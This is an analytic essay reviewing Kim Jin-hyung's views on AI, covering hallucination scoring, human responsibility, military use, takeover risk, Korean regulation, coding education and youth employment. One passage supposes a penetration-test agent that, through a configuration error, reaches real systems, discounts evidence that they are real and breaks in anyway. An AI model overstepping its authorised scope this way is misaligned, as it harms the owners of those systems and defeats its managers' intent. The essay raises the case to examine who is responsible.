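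Kim's argument works for a model that has to answer every question, but a model can also respond "I don't know." Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so "I don't know" scores better. Developers can therefore do a lot to reduce guessing. Some errors will remain, because a model can assign high confidence to a false answer, and a model that declines too often is useless.

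### Tool, agent, companion

Kim describes a scenario in which AI develops in three stages. It begins as a tool that carries out particular tasks on command, and people compete over who can use it best. In the second stage, agents plan and carry out the steps towards a goal, while people manage them and decide how much authority to give them. In the last stage, AI becomes a companion, by which Kim means AGI and superintelligence. He associates this stage with the end of labour and the start of a new civilisation, in which people would have to redefine human values such as creativity, empathy and moral responsibility.

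Later in the same slides, Kim says that AI can offer options but cannot decide, and that people must decide and answer for the decision. Yet in 2019 he defined AI as technology for automating decisions. One of his own examples, an agent that writes a report on a company, must decide which sources to trust and when it has enough data. His claim that AI cannot decide makes more sense if it is about responsibility. A court can punish a doctor or a company but not a program, so someone has to remain responsible.

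A security test that goes wrong would be harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is a tool. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent finds evidence that the systems it has reached are real, but gives that evidence too little weight and breaks in anyway.

Kim's view of responsibility would still hold in such a case, since people set up the test and would have to answer for the result. But the claim that AI only offers options would fail, because the agent would have gone beyond what its managers intended, and its poor judgement about whether the systems were real would have helped cause the break-in.

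In the April 2019 slides, Kim asked whether keeping a "man in the loop" was the way to make AI fair, explainable, safe and lawful. He left the question open, and it is harder to answer at the companion stage. A manager can check an assistant's report, but a person who approves a superintelligence's plans may not understand the alternatives. People could then keep the legal responsibility while losing most of the control. Kim doesn't explain how people would refuse or reverse such a system's choices.

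A rule that lets doctors overrule an AI system could also harm patients if the system is reliably better than doctors at the decision in question. Kim cites a test in which GPT-5 outperformed human experts on difficult medical questions. Kim's position would be stronger if he distinguished decisions about facts, such as a diagnosis, from decisions about values, such as whether a risky operation is worthwhile.

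### Military AI

In his slides, Kim presents military AI as a conflict between ethics and security. In his account of events in early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The US government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and stopped federal agencies from using its models. Kim cites press reports that Claude was still used in operations in Iran, including for targeting. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed a ban on military use from its terms and agreed to work with the Pentagon.

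Kim says that OpenAI also set limits, including no mass surveillance and no killing without human control. If so, the two companies differed less over the limits than over how to secure them. A government can reasonably argue that elected officials should decide how an army uses a lawful technology. The counterargument is that a supplier has little chance to check what happens on a secret network, so a promise without firm contract terms may mean little.

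Kim concludes that AI is no longer just an auxiliary tool and now helps design and carry out military operations. Military use is the hardest case for his claim that people decide. An officer with only seconds to approve a target that a program has selected may be responsible for the strike without having had a real chance to judge it.

Kim had noticed the dispute over weapons by 2019, when Silicon Valley engineers objected to military work and American nationalists attacked them for it. At the time, he worried that rivalry between the United States and China would damage the open sharing of AI research, which gave smaller countries access to the best methods.

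### Could AI threaten humanity?

Kim has said little about whether AI could escape human control or destroy humanity. His clearest statement is in the October 2019 keynote, where he called strong AI, AGI and superintelligence a remote prospect that belonged to the imagination. He said that only narrow AI, which does particular tasks, existed at the time.

In April of that year, Kim had also shown the results of a 2017 survey of about 350 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction. Kim presented the figure without saying whether he agreed. The researchers also expected machines to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could already do this in 2022.

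Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, is much more worried. In The Asia Business Daily's New Year interview for 2024, he estimated a 50% chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years and a 50% chance that it would then seize control, which together imply a risk of about one in four. These are personal estimates, but Hinton also defended his concern in Asia Economy's *Hinton "Will Take Away Human Control" vs Kaplan "SF Fantasy"* by challenging critics to name a case in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford AI scholar whom Kim cited on other subjects in his 2019 talks, dismissed such fears as science fiction.

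The KAIST brain scientist Kim Dae-sik has said that AI could gain autonomy within three to five years, according to Financial News' *KAIST Professor Says AI Could Gain Autonomy in 3 to 5 Years* (2026). His remark, made on a television entertainment programme, is weak evidence, but it suggests that not all Korean researchers see AI as a tool.

Kim Jin-hyung has changed his view of when AGI will arrive. In the title of his 2026 slides, he announces the arrival of the age of AGI, and he now includes superintelligence in his scenario. He hasn't given a matching account of the danger. The slides discuss what people would do and value alongside such systems, but not how anyone would keep control of them. Kim has dropped the claim that AGI is remote, so he needs another answer to Hinton.

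### Regulation

In 2019 Kim called Korea a "kingdom of regulation". He cited a finding that about 41% of the business models used by the world's 100 best-funded start-ups could not operate there, and compared the country's attitude to an old British law that required someone with a red flag to walk in front of a car. His main complaint about AI regulation was that strict privacy rules kept companies from using data. He wanted companies to be free to use personal data once they had removed identifying details, and urged parliament to pass three bills on the subject, which it did in January 2020.

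Kim had a good case that the old rules were too rigid, since they threatened chief executives with criminal penalties. But the 41% figure covers all sorts of businesses and is little evidence about AI. Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy, because people can often be identified by combining a birth date, a postcode and a few other details.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for the industry with rules on ethics and trust. *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (Jeon Su-bong, 2025) reported that companies welcomed clearer legal standards but feared that officials would apply the vague category of "high-impact" AI too widely. Kim does not appear to have commented publicly on the Act. His complaints of 2019 don't show what he would think of it, because they concerned privacy and barriers to new businesses, and he also wanted AI to be safe and fair.

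Hinton wants much stricter rules. According to AI Post's *'AI 대부' 제프리 힌턴* (2026), he warned in November 2026 of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl that could knock out power and finance that year or the next, and called for an independent body to license AI as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. Licensing would slow the start-ups that Kim wanted to help. It would be easier to justify if it applied only to the most powerful models, which few companies can afford to build.

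## Coding education, universities and jobs

Kim wanted every pupil to learn computing because he expected software and AI to reach every occupation. In the 2022 interview, he said that everyone needs a basic understanding of both, including what AI can and can't do, so they can use it to do their own work better. Yoon (2025) relates compulsory coding more narrowly to a Korean economy shaped by exporting conglomerates.

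Korea had taught computing before. Under a policy from 2000, elementary schools gave about 200 hours of computer lessons over six years, according to *디지털 대전환 시대의 모든 아이를 위한 보편적 정보 교육 확대 방안* (Kim Han-sung et al., 2021), an SPRi report on computing in schools. Pupils mostly practised using programs. In 2008 the government passed control of the lessons to regional education offices, and the hours fell. The new campaign called for pupils to write programs and learn "computational thinking", which means breaking a problem into steps a computer can carry out.

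Kim's institute, SPRi, put much of its effort into winning over schools and parents. Between September 2015 and July 2017, partly after Kim had left, it recruited 93 companies, universities and other bodies as mentors, who gave talks or hosted workplace visits for about 23,000 pupils, parents and teachers. It also ran an event for 300 parents with help from the Sejong education office and a volunteer group for software education.

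### From elective to compulsory subject

The government included software lessons for schools in its July 2014 software strategy and added them to the national curriculum in September 2015. The science and education ministries issued a joint plan in December 2016, and SPRi set out the hours and start dates in its magazine the next month. In August 2022 the government announced that it would double the compulsory hours.

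| School level | Before | 2015 curriculum | 2022 curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 12 hours on computers within practical arts | 17 hours or more on software, from 2019 | 34 hours or more, from 2026 |
| Middle | Elective | 34 hours or more, compulsory, from 2018 | 68 hours or more, from 2025 |
| High | Advanced elective | General elective, from 2018 | Elective |

These totals cover a whole level of schooling. A lesson "hour" in a Korean elementary school lasts 40 minutes, so 17 of them come to a little over 11 hours in six years, or about 0.28% of elementary teaching time. Kim Han-sung and colleagues put the average in leading countries at about 300 hours, compared with 51 in Korea under the 2015 curriculum.

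The increase is less firm than the table suggests. Jeong Young-sik (2022), in *2022 개정 실과(기술·가정) 교육과정 시안에 대한 비판적 검토*, pointed out that the draft elementary curriculum still contained only 17 hours, despite repeated promises of more, and left schools to find the rest in the time they allocate themselves. At the October 2022 hearing on the new curriculum, the education ministry kept draft wording that schools "can" schedule 68 hours or more of the subject, as Han reported in *'2022 Revised Curriculum' General Public Hearing*.

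### Lessons without enough teachers

By 2022, Kim thought that software lessons had begun but that schools were not teaching them properly. Staffing figures support his view. At the end of 2020, Korea had 3,242 middle schools and 1,034 teachers of the subject, 795 of whom held the relevant qualification. In a 2021 survey of 235 middle-school teachers, 49% taught at more than one school, and about 60% of those taught at three or more.

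The small number of hours causes part of the teacher shortage. Thirty-four hours is one lesson a week for one year, so a middle school with six classes taking the course needs only six lessons a week. That is about a third of a normal teaching load, which gives the school little reason to hire a full-time specialist. Doubling the hours makes a post easier to justify, but it also means the country needs more teachers. Moon (2025), in *South Korea eyes AI future, but classrooms struggle to prepare generation*, found that schools were still short of teachers in the year the longer middle-school course began.

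The ministries had expected to find teachers mainly by retraining existing ones. They planned short courses for 60,000 elementary teachers, 30% of the total, and more advanced courses for about 6,000. For middle schools, they planned to appoint 306 new teachers by 2020 and fill the remaining posts with teachers of other subjects. Kim thought it very hard to turn teachers into specialists in a new subject. He also acknowledged the resistance to hiring software teachers while the number of pupils was falling.

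He proposed employing practical instructors instead, much as universities use skilled teaching assistants in programming classes. He suggested developers returning from career breaks and people with two-year computing degrees, who would first take courses in education. Kim was then president of a college that awards two-year degrees, so his own graduates stood to benefit, but the idea is sensible. Jung-gu, a district of Seoul, has tried something similar on a small scale. Park's *Career-Interrupted Women Transform into Coding Specialist Village Instructors* describes ten instructors from a parents' group who trained at a job centre for women returning to work and then taught coding in local schools.

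Instructors need a common syllabus. Choi Moon-seok and Shin Seung-ki studied an elementary school that has taught computing for at least an hour a week since the 1980s. Teachers there complained that the content changed with the instructor, and parents did not know what their children were learning.

Kim also regretted not pushing for a law to support software education. SPRi had studied a draft in January 2016. Such a law might have protected the lessons from what happened to the earlier ones. The decree that names school subjects did not list informatics, as the subject is called, so in 2021 it was taught under a general clause covering other subjects the education minister considers necessary. A law could have required the government to pay for teachers, though it would not have produced them by itself.

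### Tutoring and other objections

Korean families spend heavily on private lessons, and a new compulsory subject adds to their worries. By January 2019 SPRi had counted 199 private coding academies in Seoul and 292 in the surrounding province. When the interviewer asked about children who take coding lessons before starting school, Kim said that good public teaching would remove much of the need.

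Some evidence supports this. In a survey of 2,780 parents, 66.5% paid for private software lessons, and the most common reason was that schools taught too little. At the school Choi and Shin studied, the figure was 16.2%. But the two surveys asked different groups of parents, and one school with a forty-year tradition may attract unusual families. Better lessons can also increase tutoring if grades in the subject start to count for university entrance. Kim's reply applies better to parents who want their children to learn the basics than to those who want them to rank first.

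Yoon Il-gyu and Kim Cheol surveyed parents whose children attended a university software camp, a group already keen on the subject. They considered the hours of teaching too few and wanted qualified teachers, but distrusted the government's policy. Teachers were more divided. Song found in *2015 개정교육과정의 SW교육 관한 초등 전문가 교사와 일반 교사의 인식 비교* that ordinary elementary teachers tended to think 17 hours adequate, while specialists did not. In *A Study on the Perceptions of SW·AI Education* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2023), most of the 830 teachers surveyed thought the lessons important, but those who did not give them blamed their workload and their own lack of skill, two problems that Kim Jin-hyung's instructors would help with.

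### Software-centred universities

Kim was prouder of what happened in universities. SPRi had planned a programme to teach coding to students of every subject, and the science ministry launched it in the second half of 2015. The universities also open courses to the public, as Park Jae-deuk of Korea University explained in an article on his university's plans.

The programme at first supported only 14 of the country's 189 general universities, or 7.4%, according to Lee (2016) in *한국형 CS50(K-CS50) 도입 방안*. Lee, a researcher at SPRi, proposed a Korean version of CS50, Harvard's popular introduction to computer science, which could reach students at universities without a grant. By 2024 the programme had grown to 58 universities.

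How much students gained is harder to measure. Counting students who took a course doesn't show whether they can use what they learned. Comparing the chosen universities with the rest would also mislead, because the chosen ones probably had stronger computing departments from the start. A fairer test would follow students at universities that narrowly won the competition and at those that narrowly lost.

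### Will better jobs follow?

Kim said in 2022 that AI and computing are tools for automation and eliminate existing jobs very quickly. He argued that new technology has historically created many better and more prosperous jobs afterward, but that this requires industry to keep innovating, schools to prepare young people for new conditions, and existing workers to retrain. He regarded this preparation as a duty of the state.

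Kim's call for retraining fills a gap in SPRi's 2014 proposals, but he did not explain who would pay for it or how a 50-year-old would live while learning a new occupation. The appeal to history also leaves out that better jobs can take several decades to appear, and that the people who lost the old ones may never get them.

In the March 2026 slides, Kim associates the last stage of AI development with "the end of labour". Retraining helps if machines take over only some tasks, but if they can also learn the new tasks and do them more cheaply, there may be no better job to retrain for. Kim presents this stage as a scenario, so he can consistently recommend retraining for the years before it. But a state that took the scenario seriously would also have to plan how people would get an income without work, and his proposals for universities do not cover that.

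The forecast about doctors in Kim's book shows how easily such predictions go wrong. The forecast was that machines would do 80% of doctors' work by about 2030, and Librairie Coréenne's extracts include the example of a machine that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from an image. In February 2024, thousands of Korean trainee doctors walked out over a plan to admit more medical students, and large hospitals had to postpone operations. AI has since become better at diagnosis than the book's readers could have expected, but interpreting an image is only one of a doctor's many tasks, so a forecast about tasks does not translate directly into a number of jobs.

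AI may already be affecting young Koreans' employment. Han Jin-soo and Oh Sam-il of the Bank of Korea used national pension records to compare employment in July 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, with July 2025. In *AI 확산과 청년고용 위축* (2025), they found that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs, and that 208,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in the exposed industries. Han and Oh attribute the difference to AI replacing a beginner's textbook knowledge more easily than a senior colleague's experience.

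Korea also has fewer young people each year, which would reduce their employment even without AI. That alone would not explain why almost all the losses were in industries exposed to AI. A slump after the pandemic boom in technology hiring might explain some of them, and the study can't fully separate its effect from that of AI. Still, the pattern casts doubt on Kim's argument. Youth employment in computer programming and related services fell by about 11%, and training more young people in computing will not help them much if companies stop hiring beginners.

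In the same study, youth employment fell less in industries such as health and education, where AI is widely applicable but tends to assist people. This fits Kim's advice to teach everyone to strengthen their own work with AI, whatever their occupation.

### What universities should teach

Kim thinks AI has undermined the university degree as proof of ability. Students can submit an essay or a program that a chatbot wrote, and professors increasingly use AI to mark it. Some employers look at practical skills instead of degrees. In the slides, he expects that fast calculation, memorising and following set procedures will lose value, while defining problems, working with AI and taking responsibility for decisions will become more valuable.

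Kim wants teachers to grade how students design a solution and develop their reasoning, and to set problems that have no model answer. Students would explain why they chose a method, work in teams on real data and check the AI's output. Professors would become designers of questions. As an example, Kim cites the Wharton business school, which he says now requires students to use AI and grades them on their prompts and how well they detect hallucinations.

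Kim's main example is an exercise on the urban heat island, the tendency of cities to be warmer than the countryside around them. It has three steps:

1. Students use GPT to organise the concept, its causes and the main variables, such as surface temperature and the share of green space.
2. They build a simulation with MATLAB or PyTorch, two programming tools, to predict how the heat would spread over time.
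3. They use GPT again to summarise the results and draft a policy proposal, for instance to plant more trees in the city centre.

Suppose the students find that districts with 10 percentage points more green space are 0.6°C cooler on summer nights. Their simulation predicts that raising a district's green space from 20% to 30% would cool it by 0.6°C. But greener districts may also have less traffic and fewer tall buildings. If those factors account for half of the temperature difference, adding green space would cool the district by only 0.3°C. GPT could write an equally persuasive proposal with either number, so to understand the problem, students have to ask why the greener districts are cooler rather than only polish the proposal.

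A teacher who marks only the final document could easily miss this difference, which is a good reason to grade the reasoning. But a chatbot can also write a convincing account of how a student supposedly reached an answer, so teachers would have to question students in person, perhaps by changing an assumption and asking what happens to the forecast. That takes far more staff time than marking a written exam, and Kim's slides contain no estimate of the cost.

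### Coding for all when AI writes the code

Kim accepts that AI has already automated repetitive programming, and says it can turn logic into code dozens of times faster than a person. He says employers now look for people who can check AI-written code and connect it to what a business needs. This weakens the case for teaching every pupil to code as preparation for a programming job. The case for teaching computational thinking is less affected, because someone still has to decide what a program should do and check that it does it.

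Checking also requires some knowledge of code. When ChatGPT disputed its own correct program for comparing 3.9 with 3.11, anyone who could read those few lines could tell that the program was right. Anyone else had to trust the chatbot or find another way to test it. But for most people, testing the result will often be enough, just as drivers can notice a faulty brake without being able to repair it.

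Kim's answer therefore best supports a short general course in which pupils write small programs, predict what the programs will do and find the mistakes. It is a weaker argument for training large numbers of professional coders. The people best able to check AI's code have usually spent years writing their own, and if companies leave the simple work to AI, beginners will need another way to get that experience. Universities could provide some of that experience by having students build and repair programs without AI before they learn to supervise it.
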